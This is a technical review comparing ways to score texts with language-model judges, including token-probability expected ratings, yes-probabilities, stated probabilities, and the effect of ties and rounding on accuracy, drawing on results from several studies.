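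The mean also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. A text that is certain to get a 3 ties with one equally likely to get a 2 or a 4, which is reasonable only if the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. An alternative that uses only the order of the ratings is to take the probability that a rating drawn for the first text is higher than one drawn for the second, and subtract the probability that it is lower. For stories A and B, these probabilities are 0.33 and 0.24, so A is still ahead. On RewardBench, this method was almost exactly as accurate as the mean, at 87.8% for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama, so the assumption of equal steps seems to have done little harm there. However, when used to rank many texts, the method can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

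Unlike these scores, the spread of the distribution gives a weak indication of how much people would disagree about a text. Wang and colleagues compared the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution with that of the human ratings for 1,000 chatbot responses, each with several human ratings. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.36 for correctness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.24 for helpfulness, but about zero for complexity and verbosity.

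### Asking the judge to state the probabilities

A developer without access to token probabilities could ask the judge to write out how likely each rating is. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) compared this approach with using token probabilities on 96,800 journal articles. UK universities had submitted the articles to the Research Excellence Framework 2021, a national review in which expert panels scored research from 1* (nationally relevant) to 4* (world leading). The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw the review's criteria and each article's title and abstract.

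With one prompt, the researchers asked the judge for only a score. A typical reply was "Score: 3*", in which the number is the fourth token. For one article, the probabilities for that token were 0.9968 for "3", 0.0032 for "2" and 0.00005 for "4", which gives an expected rating of 2.997. With the second prompt, they asked the judge to estimate the percentage chance of each score. If the estimates were 10%, 20%, 35% and 35% for scores of 1 to 4, the article's score was 2.95. The researchers ran each prompt five times per article. They also had results from an earlier study with a standard prompt that let the judge discuss the article before scoring it.

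The review had destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Thelwall and Yang gave each article the average score of the department that submitted it. This average is a crude estimate of an article's own score, which lowers the correlations for every method but should not favour one method over another.

Averaging over token probabilities gave slightly higher Spearman correlations than the standard prompt overall, and the highest of any method in 24 of the 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles. The method was best in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields, some of which were very small (Classics had 55 articles). The most likely score from the short prompt did worse than the standard prompt, so averaging more than offset any loss from not having the judge discuss the article.

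The stated percentages did much worse than the standard prompt. More than half of the replies gave the same percentages, 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, which produce an average score of 2.9. Almost all the replies gave 1* a 10% chance, although it was never the judge's top choice. Choosing the score with the highest percentage worked better than averaging, but not as well as the standard prompt. Thelwall and Yang suggest that the judge may have been repeating a familiar pattern with little regard for the article. They tested only one wording of the request, because trying others on so many articles would have been expensive.

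The researchers also checked whether each set of probabilities matched the scores from other runs of the same prompt. The token probabilities matched closely, but the stated percentages did not. For example, when the judge gave 3* a 40% chance, more than 90% of the scores were 3*. This part of the comparison is less convincing because each run's score was the option with the highest percentage. A judge that correctly gave 3* a 40% chance in every run would also score 3* every time if the other options had lower percentages.

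These results differ from Landesberg's, in which stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities. He asked which of two answers was better and measured calibration, while Thelwall and Yang asked for a rating on four levels of quality and measured ranking.

An expected rating computed from one run's token probabilities still varies between runs. In five runs on one article, it ranged from 3.08 to 3.18. The token probabilities depend on the words before the score, and they sometimes changed even when the reply was identical. Thelwall and Yang therefore recommend averaging five expected ratings. They add that many standard prompts, perhaps 100 per article, might be more accurate but would cost much more.

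### When one rating has nearly all the probability

Expected ratings can still bunch together. In the research study, the most common distributions put nearly all the probability on 3* or on 4*. *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when GPT-4o-mini rated companies' climate reports from 1 to 5, with most of the weighted averages close to whole numbers.

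Averaging still helped. The researchers compared 147 European companies on an "A-List" of climate leaders with more than 1,200 others. At the best cut-off for written ratings, the share of companies that passed was 39 percentage points higher on the A-List than among the others. For expected ratings, the difference was 44 points. A finer score has a small built-in advantage on this measure because it offers more cut-offs to choose from. Another measure, which also reflects how far apart the two groups' scores are, rose only from 0.180 to 0.184.

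## What direct comparisons of the methods found

A fair comparison of scoring methods uses the same model, texts and criteria for each, so that any difference in the results comes from the method. The best-known early comparison of yes-probabilities with written ratings from 0 to 100 used different models for the two methods. A later comparison used the same models for both methods, but with a rating scale shorter than 0 to 100.

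### An early comparison with different models

In April 2023, Chen and colleagues tested both methods on four kinds of text. OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for ChatGPT at the time, so they used ChatGPT only for the written ratings. The yes-probabilities came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model with similar training to ChatGPT, and its predecessor text-davinci-001, which had no training on human feedback.

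People had already scored all four sets of texts, which were 320 summaries of 20 news articles from SummEval, 124 conversations, 1,000 storylines (five for each of 200 openings), and paraphrases of 761 sentences from Twitter (about nine for each). The table gives Spearman correlations with the human scores. The written ratings were generated with greedy decoding.

| Text and quality | Written rating, ChatGPT | Yes-probability, text-davinci-003 | Yes-probability, text-davinci-001 |
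|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, overall | 0.499 | 0.379 | 0.303 |
| Paraphrases, overall | 0.465 | 0.444 | 0.158 |
| Conversations, overall | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.394 |
| Summaries, coherence | 0.522 | 0.574 | −0.017 |
| Summaries, fluency | 0.193 | 0.329 | −0.056 |
| Summaries, factual consistency | 0.433 | 0.352 | 0.197 |
| Summaries, relevance | 0.460 | 0.281 | 0.084 |

Across all four tasks in the study, the written rating did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, and Chen and colleagues recommended it as the most effective and stable method. For conversations, the study covered ten qualities, and text-davinci-003's yes-probability had the higher correlation for three of them: likeability, inquisitiveness and overall quality. Its correlation was much higher than the written rating's for inquisitiveness (0.590 compared with 0.423) and much lower for diversity (0.249 compared with 0.483).

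Written ratings succeeded most clearly on stories. Perplexity, which measures only how predictable a text is, had a correlation of 0.324 with the human scores for stories, and the correlation for text-davinci-003's yes-probability was not much higher.

### Hard and easy pairs

Chen and colleagues also drew 200 random pairs of texts from each dataset and measured how well each method ordered them. For stories and paraphrases, they split the pairs into hard ones, whose two human scores are close together, and easy ones, whose scores are far apart. The table shows tau-b for each group.

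| Pairs | Yes-probability, text-davinci-003 | Written rating, greedy | Written rating, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, hard | 0.279 | 0.168 | 0.185 |
| Stories, medium | 0.368 | 0.626 | 0.473 |
| Stories, easy | 0.667 | 0.825 | 0.743 |
| Stories, all | 0.332 | 0.362 | 0.312 |
| Paraphrases, hard | 0.255 | 0.153 | 0.278 |
| Paraphrases, medium | 0.192 | 0.385 | 0.400 |
| Paraphrases, easy | 0.591 | 0.570 | 0.538 |
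| Paraphrases, all | 0.286 | 0.312 | 0.349 |

The yes-probability did better than the written rating on hard story pairs and worse on medium and easy ones. But on hard paraphrase pairs, it did better than the greedily decoded ratings but not the sampled ones, and on easy paraphrase pairs it did slightly better than both.

Tau-b can favour scores with many ties, as it did in the G-Eval results, so it is a poor measure for this comparison. Gondara and colleagues give an example in which the correct order of three texts is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. Tau-b is 0.82, but a program using these verdicts to pick the best text would choose A only half the time.

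The published figures are precise enough to show how much this matters for the stories. If a score has no ties, its tau-b on N pairs with different human scores is (C − D)/N, where C is the number of pairs it orders as the human scores do and D is the number it orders the other way. On hard stories, text-davinci-003's 0.279 equals 31/111 and text-davinci-001's 0.063 equals 7/111, so there were 111 hard pairs. The same calculation gives 57 medium pairs and 18 easy ones, leaving 14 of the 200 pairs with equal human scores. These numbers also reproduce both models' tau-b for all 200 pairs. The next table shows the counts that fit, and its accuracy figures treat a tie as half a point.

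| Story pairs | Yes-probability: right, wrong, tied | Greedy rating: right, wrong, tied | Accuracy, yes-probability | Accuracy, greedy rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 hard | 71, 40, 0 | 49, 33, 29 | 64% | 57% |
| 57 medium | 39, 18, 0 | 37, 6, 14 | 68% | 77% |
| 18 easy | 15, 3, 0 | 15, 1, 2 | 83% | 89% |
| All 186 | 125, 61, 0 | 101, 40, 45 | 67% | 66% |

Two sets of counts fit for the greedy ratings on hard pairs, and the set given here is the more plausible. The other has only 7 ties and gives an accuracy of 58%.

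By this measure, the two methods were about equally accurate overall, although the written ratings had a higher tau-b. There were only 18 easy pairs, and both methods ordered 15 of them correctly. The gap between 0.667 and 0.825 comes from two pairs that one method ordered wrongly and the other scored as ties. On hard pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, so the 7-point advantage of the yes-probability could easily be due to chance.

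There were only 51 hard paraphrase pairs. The yes-probability ordered 32 correctly and 19 incorrectly, while the sampled ratings ordered 28 correctly and 15 incorrectly and tied on 8. If a tie counts as half correct, both methods scored 32 out of 51, so the sampled ratings' higher tau-b on these pairs comes entirely from how tau-b treats ties.

The Spearman correlations are better evidence about stories in general than the pairs are, because they cover all 1,000 storylines. The correlation is still 0.12 higher for ChatGPT's ratings.

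### Two explanations

Chen and colleagues suggest that the yes-probability did well on hard pairs because it is a decimal number, while ChatGPT's ratings were whole numbers from 0 to 100. The counts for hard stories give this some support. The yes-probability had no ties, and it got 22 more pairs right and 7 more wrong than the greedy ratings did, as one would expect if it broke most of the greedy ratings' ties correctly.

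But the extra precision did not help on medium pairs, where the yes-probability ordered 2 more pairs correctly than the written rating did, but also 12 more incorrectly. Precision removes ties, but it only helps if the model can tell which text is better. Text-davinci-001's probabilities are just as precise, yet it ordered 59 hard story pairs correctly and 52 incorrectly, little better than guessing.

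Chen and colleagues attribute the better overall performance of written ratings to how the scores were distributed. On stories, most yes-probabilities were in a narrow range with a sharp peak, while the written ratings were more evenly spread. They argue that the wider spread let ChatGPT distinguish more texts.

This explanation is less convincing. A narrow range cannot lower a Spearman correlation unless different scores become equal, and the tau-b figures suggest that this rarely happened. Bunching should also lower Pearson correlation more than Spearman. But on stories, the yes-probability's Pearson correlation was 0.434, higher than its Spearman correlation of 0.379 and closer to that of the written ratings (0.517). The small differences between yes-probabilities may have been mostly noise, or ChatGPT may have been a better judge of stories.

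### The effect of using different models

The written ratings came from ChatGPT and the yes-probabilities from text-davinci models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. With the method unchanged, replacing text-davinci-001 with text-davinci-003 raised the yes-probability's correlation by 0.08 for stories, 0.29 for paraphrases and 0.59 for the coherence of summaries. On the same three, the correlations for ChatGPT's written rating and text-davinci-003's yes-probability differed by at most 0.12. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 are more alike than the two davinci models, but even a modest difference between them could account for gaps of this size.

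The two methods also used different prompts. Chen and colleagues tried five prompts for written ratings of stories, and the correlations ranged from 0.461 to 0.508. Even the lowest was well above the correlation for the yes-probability, so a lucky choice of rating prompt does not explain the result. But they tried only one yes-or-no question for stories, and it asked about writing and consistency together. A better question might have narrowed the gap.

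At least one of the study's other findings did not hold for a newer judge. When ChatGPT compared two storylines directly, its tau-b was 0.197, compared with 0.362 when it rated them separately. Chen and colleagues suspect this was because ChatGPT judged most of the storylines to be poor and had trouble choosing between two bad ones. Landesberg got the opposite result with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. With ties counted as half, GPT-5's accuracy was 80.6% using direct comparison and 60.5% using separate ratings from 0 to 100. The 2023 results on yes-probabilities could also be specific to the models and texts of the time.

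### Three scores from the same judge

Girrbach and colleagues got all three kinds of score from each judge, which avoided the problem of different models. The yes-probability prompt listed criteria such as relevance, accuracy and safety and asked whether the response was good. The expected-rating prompt listed almost the same criteria and asked for a whole number from 0 to 10. The judge had to answer both prompts immediately. For the written rating, the judge wrote feedback first and then a score from 1 to 10, using a description of each level.

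The researchers used three tests. The first measured accuracy on 30,616 pairs of responses from ten benchmarks, with ties between written ratings broken at random. The second measured Pearson correlation with human or GPT-4 ratings on seven benchmarks. In the third, 22 models answered 1,000 prompts, and the researchers used Spearman correlation to compare each judge's ranking of the answers with GPT-5-mini's. The table shows averages for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, Microsoft's Phi-4, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Selene-1 70B, a model trained as a judge.

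| Test | Judge | Yes-probability | Expected rating | Written rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| | Phi-4 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| | Selene-1 70B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Pearson correlation | Qwen3 14B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| | Phi-4 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| | Selene-1 70B | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
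| Agreement with reference ranking | Qwen3 14B | 0.41 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| | Phi-4 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| | Selene-1 70B | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The expected rating had the highest pairwise accuracy for three of the four judges but did very poorly for Qwen3 14B. The yes-probability was more accurate than the written rating for Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, slightly less accurate for Llama and clearly less accurate for Selene-1. Girrbach and colleagues write that both probability methods "consistently match or exceed" the written rating, but their results include these exceptions.

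With two more judges, Qwen3 32B and Qwen2.5 72B, the yes-probability had an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.75 and 0.76 for written ratings. It was therefore more accurate for four of the six judges, although three of those four are Qwen models.

The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. On JudgeBench and RewardBench-2, the yes-probability beat the written rating by 3 to 15 percentage points for all four judges in the table. JudgeBench pairs correct answers to difficult questions with incorrect ones, so asking the judge a yes-or-no question may suit it well.

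The yes-probability did worst on LFQA, a set of long answers to open questions. Selene-1's accuracy on LFQA was 47% with the yes-probability and 74% with written ratings. Without LFQA, the yes-probability's average disadvantage with Selene-1 would shrink from 4 points to about 1. The yes-probability may do poorly on LFQA because both answers in a pair are often acceptable, so the judge gives "yes" almost the same probability for each.

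On the ranking test, where saturation does little harm, the probability of "yes" did about as well as the written rating for three judges and worse only for Selene-1. Written ratings have an advantage on the Pearson test, probably partly because of saturation and partly because the reference scores came from a similar scale of 1 to 5.

### Why the expected rating failed for Qwen

Qwen3 14B's expected ratings ranked responses slightly backwards, with a correlation of −0.15. Girrbach and colleagues attribute its poor ratings to badly calibrated token probabilities, but poor calibration does not easily explain a reversed ranking. The other two Qwen judges had the same problem. Qwen3 32B's expected rating had an average accuracy of 0.57, but only 0.39 on JudgeBench.

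The cause could be that Qwen models write one digit at a time, so a rating of 10 begins with the token "1". A program that reads only the next token would then treat the probability of a 10 as the probability of a 1. Suppose a judge gives probability 0.6 to 10 and 0.4 to 9 for an excellent response. The expected rating should be 9.6, but the program would calculate 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2, which is lower than the score of a mediocre response that is certain to get a 7.

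This would reduce accuracy most where many responses deserve a 10. On LFQA, the three Qwen judges' expected ratings had accuracies of 0.77 or 0.78, slightly better than their written ratings, which would make sense if few of those answers seemed perfect. Llama 3 models write 10 as one token, so they would not have the problem. If this explanation is correct, a scale of 0 to 9 would fix the problem, and the Qwen results would be weak evidence about expected ratings in general. Checking the explanation would require measuring how much probability the Qwen judges gave to "1".

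### A judge that could not follow the prompts

Prometheus did not follow the yes-or-no prompt or the prompt for expected ratings. Its average pairwise accuracy was 0.07 for the yes-probability and 0.00 for the expected rating, compared with 0.66 for its written ratings. Guessing would give 0.50, so the researchers must have counted equal or missing scores as errors in the first two conditions. Prometheus had learned to write feedback before giving a score, but both prompts required an immediate answer.

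The model's activations still contained useful information about quality. Girrbach and colleagues trained probes on them that reached an accuracy of 0.73, higher than that of the model's written ratings. The probes did not need human labels. One version learned from pairs in which a strong model had written the good response and a weak model the bad one, and it was as accurate as a version trained on GPT-4's preferences.

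Probes helped the other judges less. Qwen3 14B's accuracy was 0.78 with either a probe or the yes-probability, and Phi-4's was 0.80 with either its best probe or its expected rating. A developer who already has usable token probabilities may therefore gain little from training a probe for this purpose.

### How much the prompts matter

Each judge supplied all three scores, but the written rating differed from the others in more than how the score was read. For the written rating, the judge was given a more detailed description of the scale and wrote feedback before deciding. The published prompt for the 1 to 10 scale also describes ten levels but asks for "an integer number between 1 and 5". The average ratings were often above 8, so the judges evidently used the 10-point scale.

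The comparison between the yes-probability and the expected rating is cleaner because their prompts were so similar. The expected rating was more accurate by 4 points for Phi-4, 5 for Llama and 8 for Selene-1. For these judges, a question with 11 possible answers gave more information than one with two, even though the program used the probabilities in both cases.

The comparison with written ratings is harder to interpret. The yes-probability could have done better for Qwen3 14B because it avoids ties, because the judge did not write feedback first, or because the question was easier to answer. Reading both the written and the expected rating from the same replies would separate the effect of ties from the other two.

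### The missing test on a 0 to 100 scale

None of these studies compares the yes-probability with a written 0 to 100 rating using the same judge and the same texts. Chen and colleagues used a 0 to 100 scale, but with different models for the two methods. Girrbach and colleagues kept the models the same and used a shorter scale. A direct test would be simple with an open model such as Llama. The judge would see the same criteria in both prompts and answer immediately, and researchers would compare both sets of scores with human ratings, counting ties as half.

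The closest test using the full 0 to 100 scale is by Gondara and colleagues. Their judges gave each chatbot response a rating on that scale and a written verdict of "accept" or "reject". The study used the verdict itself rather than its probability. The table compares the ratings and verdicts with reference scores from GPT-4. Tau-a is Kendall's tau without the adjustment for ties. The last two columns show how often the judge's top-scoring response to a prompt was also among GPT-4's best, with ties broken at random.

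| Judge | Tau-b, verdict | Tau-b, 0 to 100 | Tau-a, verdict | Tau-a, 0 to 100 | Best response, verdict | Best response, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.222 | 0.384 | 50.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.517 | 0.502 | 0.210 | 0.398 | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.462 | 0.401 | 0.156 | 0.297 | 48.1% | 53.7% |

Choosing at random would pick a best response 35.7% of the time. The written rating does better than the verdict on tau-a and at picking a best response, but the verdict scores higher on tau-b for all three judges. Ties distort tau-b here as they did in the story pairs, but this time they favor the verdict, which has more of them.

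These results show how much a developer loses by keeping only the written "yes" or "no", but not how the probability of "yes" would compare with the rating. Gondara and colleagues note that using the probability would make the binary score almost continuous, so their results apply to written answers produced by greedy decoding rather than to yes-or-no questions in general.

They also tested whether better scores lead to better training data. They used DeepSeek's scores to choose responses, trained small models on those responses, and had four other judges evaluate the results. Models trained on the chosen data generally beat those trained on random data, but no scoring format reliably beat another. The verdict did slightly worse than the 0 to 100 rating in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the differences were too small for the experiment to confirm. The formats selected mostly different responses,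 so there may have been many selections that were good enough.

Gera and colleagues' *JuStRank* (2024) compares several prompt formats, but uses them to rank whole systems rather than individual texts. Its prompt for a numeric score, as reprinted in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), gives the range as 0 to 10 in one place and 1 to 10 in another.

*Beyond Yes and No* (2023) applies the idea to search engines and describes three ways to ask a model how relevant a document is: a yes-or-no question, a set of finer labels and a rating scale. The yes-or-no version uses the normalised probability of "yes" as the score. As its full title indicates, scoring finer labels improved the rankings. This agrees with the advantage of expected ratings for Phi-4, Llama and Selene-1, but relevance to a search is a narrower judgement than the quality of a story.

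### Comparisons on factual answers

Research on confidence offers a similar comparison between stated confidence, which resembles a 0 to 100 rating, and P(True), which resembles the probability of "yes". Researchers can compare how well each separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) did this for trivia questions, with 99 questions for each model:

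| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, P(True) | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.956 | 0.920 | 0.029 | 0.133 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.048 | 0.075 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated for both models, but each method ranked answers better for one of them. The difference in ranking is too small to favor either method. DeepSeek answered 90.9% of the questions correctly, so its AUROC depends on only nine wrong answers. Its P(True) was poorly calibrated because it averaged 0.776, well below the model's accuracy, though Platt scaling could correct much of this.

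The results were much more one-sided for questions about tables. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 for three models. For Gemini it was 0.507, close to the 0.5 expected from random scores, while stated confidence reached 0.812. By contrast, yes-probabilities separated right from wrong answers well in Gulati and Wunder's tests on grade-school maths. How well the method works can therefore vary greatly with the model and the task.

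These tests are only indirect evidence about text quality. P(True) does not always come from token probabilities, because researchers can also estimate it by sampling several verdicts. The models were also judging their own answers, and a model that misreads a table when answering may misread it again when checking the answer. A model judging someone else's story does not have that problem, but it must rate the story without a correct answer to compare it with.

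## Why finer scores help when texts are close in quality

A judge that writes only multiples of five will often give the same rating to two stories of slightly different quality. A finer score can separate them, but this helps only if the better story tends to get the higher score. A simple model shows how much each condition matters.

### How rounding produces ties

Suppose a judge assesses quality perfectly on a scale of 0 to 100 and then rounds to the nearest multiple of five. Stories of quality 83 and 84 both get 85, but a story of quality 82 gets 80, because the boundary between those ratings is at 82.5. Two texts get different ratings only if a boundary lies between them. If the boundaries are w points apart and the texts are equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, two texts that differ by d points, where d is smaller than w, get different ratings with probability d/w and tie with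 probability 1 − d/w.

When the ratings differ, this judge is always right. When they tie, a program that picks at random is right half the time, so

accuracy = d/w + (1 − d/w)/2 = 1/2 + d/(2w).

When the judge scores in steps of five points, it picks the better of two texts 60% of the time if they are 1 point apart, 90% of the time if they are 4 points apart, and every time if they are at least 5 points apart. Using every whole number would raise the 60% to 100%, but could not improve the result for texts at least 5 points apart.

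Real judges also make mistakes. In the next table, the judge's impression of each text is the text's true quality plus a normally distributed error. The table shows how often the judge would pick the better of two texts that are 1 point apart if a coin flip decides ties.

| Standard deviation of the error | No rounding | Whole numbers | Multiples of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
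| 1 | 76% | 74% | 60% |
| 2 | 64% | 64% | 59% |
| 5 | 56% | 56% | 55% |

With an error of 1 point, rounding to multiples of five lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points. With an error of 5 points, accuracy is close to chance, and the extra digits are almost all noise. Whole-number scores are nearly as accurate as unrounded scores in every row. The decimals of a yes-probability would therefore add little to a 0 to 100 rating if judges used all 101 values, but they effectively use far fewer.

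A calculation by Landesberg shows the same diminishing returns. He kept the judge's noise fixed and varied the number of score values available when choosing the best answer to a prompt. With 5 values, the chosen answers captured 40.8% of the possible gain over picking at random. This rose to 54.9% with 20 values, 57.3% with 100 and 57.6% with continuous scores.

Information that has little to do with quality can also break ties. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges' ratings using the length of each answer, the gain from selection rose by 2.6 percentage points on average. But among pairs with different scores, the share in the right order fell by 3.7 points.

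Noise can be useful when ratings are averaged. If a judge always rounds scores of 83 and 87 to 85, repeating the question will never separate the two texts. If the scores vary a little before rounding, the better text will sometimes get 90 and the worse one will sometimes get 80, so their average ratings will differ. Engineers add noise to signals for the same reason, a technique called dithering. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages eight ratings for each response, all requested in a single call.

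### One pair of runs, judged 100 times

Kwok and colleagues give an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents do tasks on the command line. An agent had to rewrite a slow database query so that it ran faster but produced the same output. In one run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. In another, it gave up on the original query twice, then ran it on a modified copy of the database to get output for comparison. The rewritten query from the second run failed the benchmark's hidden test.

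The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated both runs in one prompt. Its reasoning reliably identified the flawed check but described the difference in mild terms such as "slightly cleaner". The researchers repeated the evaluation 100 times with each kind of score. The last column below counts a tie as half.

| Score | Correct run higher | Tie | Failed run higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
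| Written rating, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56% |
| Expected rating, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% |
| Expected rating, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |

The jump from 12 to 69 exaggerates the benefit of the expected rating. Coin flips would settle about 44 of the written rating's 88 ties correctly and raise its accuracy to about 56%, so the fairer comparison is 56% with 69%. If the expected rating was also right in the 12 evaluations that the written rating got right, it broke 57 of the 88 ties correctly, or 65%. Wang and colleagues found a similar figure, about 70%, for chatbot responses.

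The written rating was always right when it gave different scores, so averaging all 100 written ratings would have put the correct run first. A developer who prefers no answer to a wrong one might want the ties. The further improvement from 69% to 77% with 20 levels is small enough to be due to chance.

### Results for the whole benchmark

On Terminal-Bench, Gemini's written ratings tied in 26.7% of comparisons, while its expected ratings never tied. Averaging 16 written ratings reduced the ties to 5.5%, as the dithering argument predicts. The expected rating ranked the correct run first in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation and in 77.5% when averaged over 16.

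Kwok and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 73.1% at a "granularity" of 1 to 77.5% at a granularity of 20. They define granularity as the number of levels on the scale, but a scale with one level would give every run the same score. Elsewhere they describe increasing the number of token probabilities they read, so a granularity of 1 probably means reading only the most likely rating, which is the same as the written rating. If so, the 4.4-point improvement comes from averaging over the distribution and doesn't show whether 20 levels are better than 5.

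Part of the improvement may also come from how the researchers count ties. They define accuracy as the share of pairs in which the correct run scores higher, so a tie seems to count as a mistake. If the 73.1% is for an average of 16 written ratings, 5.5% of the pairs were ties. Counting each tie as half correct would then raise that accuracy to about 75.9% and reduce the expected rating's advantage to 1.6 points.

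They also divided the average score gap between correct and failed runs by the standard deviation of the gap. This ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799, which again suggests a small effect. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, accuracy would rise from 78.1% to 78.8%.

How ties are counted matters even more in a test with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 analysed both runs and rated them from 1 to 10. It does not return token probabilities, so Gemini read the analysis and provided the expected ratings. The fourth column of the table adds half of the ties to the published accuracy of the written ratings.

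| Evaluations averaged | Written rating, as published | Ties | Written rating, ties as half | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

When ties count as half correct, the expected rating has no advantage at any number of evaluations, so Gemini seems to have broken GPT-5.5's ties no better than chance. This may be because Gemini is a weaker judge, and GPT-5.5's own probabilities could still have helped.

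When Girrbach and colleagues broke ties at random, though, the expected rating still beat the written rating for Phi-4, Llama and Selene-1. Finer scores can therefore contain real information about which text is better, but their benefit has to be measured against written ratings with ties broken at random.

Kwok and colleagues improved accuracy by a similar amount by replacing one general rating with three, for meeting the task's requirements, producing the right output format and being free of errors. Each rating alone was 75.2% to 76.4% accurate, and their average was 78.3% accurate.

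They then used the full method, with 20 levels, eight evaluations and all three criteria, to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task. The success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. Choosing the best attempt every time would have raised it to 92.1%, so the method achieved 38% of the possible gain.

### Ties between answers to the same prompt

In Landesberg's main experiment, with four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible ratings. It gave both answers the same rating in 66.5% of pairs from the same prompt, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. That tie rate is equivalent to having only 1.5 effective levels for telling these answers apart.

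Selecting the best answer requires one answer to be rated above all the others, which was even rarer. In a subset of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the highest rating 99% of the time. A program using these ratings would nearly always have to pick at random among the tied answers, which helps explain why GPT-5's ratings captured only 21% of the possible gain.

The correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores hid the problem because differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's ratings and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is

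r = r(between) × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r(within) × √(0.26 × 0.19),

where r(between) is the correlation between the prompts' average scores and r(within) is the correlation after subtracting those averages. Since r(within) was 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. The remaining 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts, so a judge with no ability to rank answers to the same prompt could still have an overall correlation of 0.41.

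Including easy choices hides the problem further. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain rose to 67.2%, but GPT-5 was no better at choosing between the four similar answers.

He also tested five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Ties | Right order when not tied | Share of possible gain |
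|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude were about equally accurate when they gave two texts different ratings, but GPT-5.2 had far fewer ties and captured much more of the gain. Claude and Llama tied equally often, but Claude captured more than twice as much of the gain as Llama because its ratings were more accurate. Ties and errors both matter, as in the rounding model, and reducing Llama's ties would do little to correct its errors.

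Landesberg had the judge rate each answer five times and averaged the ratings. Ties for the highest rating fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but the share of correct choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the new distinctions must have been little better than chance.

### Showing the judge both texts

A developer can show the judge both texts and ask which is better, instead of asking for a finer score. In Landesberg's test of GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the achieved share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both gain figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

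In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same rating when it scored them separately, although one had a higher reference score. When it compared the two answers directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. It could therefore distinguish many of the answers it had rated equally. Its accuracy in these comparisons ranged from 66.3% for the smallest differences in quality to 94.1% for the largest.

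Seeing both texts can introduce a new error, since the judge may favour a text for being first or second. Gondara and colleagues measured this bias, which Landesberg did not, by showing pairs of responses to three judges in both orders. On a scale from −2 to +2, ratings shifted by an average of 0.33 towards the second response for DeepSeek and Qwen, and by 0.89 towards the first for Nemotron. When the two responses were identical, DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie at least 95% of the time, but Nemotron did so only 42.3% of the time.

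This bias can outweigh the benefit of having fewer ties. Gondara and colleagues also ran a tournament in which each judge compared every pair of responses to a prompt once, with the earlier response in the list always shown first. For prompts with four responses, Nemotron chose the first one in the list 67.5% of the time, although its position was almost unrelated to its quality. The table compares the tournament with separate ratings from 0 to 100.

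| Judge | Ties, ratings | Ties, tournament | Picked a best response, ratings | Picked a best response, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.3% | 7.2% | 60.7% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.1% | 3.6% | 61.6% | 53.6% |
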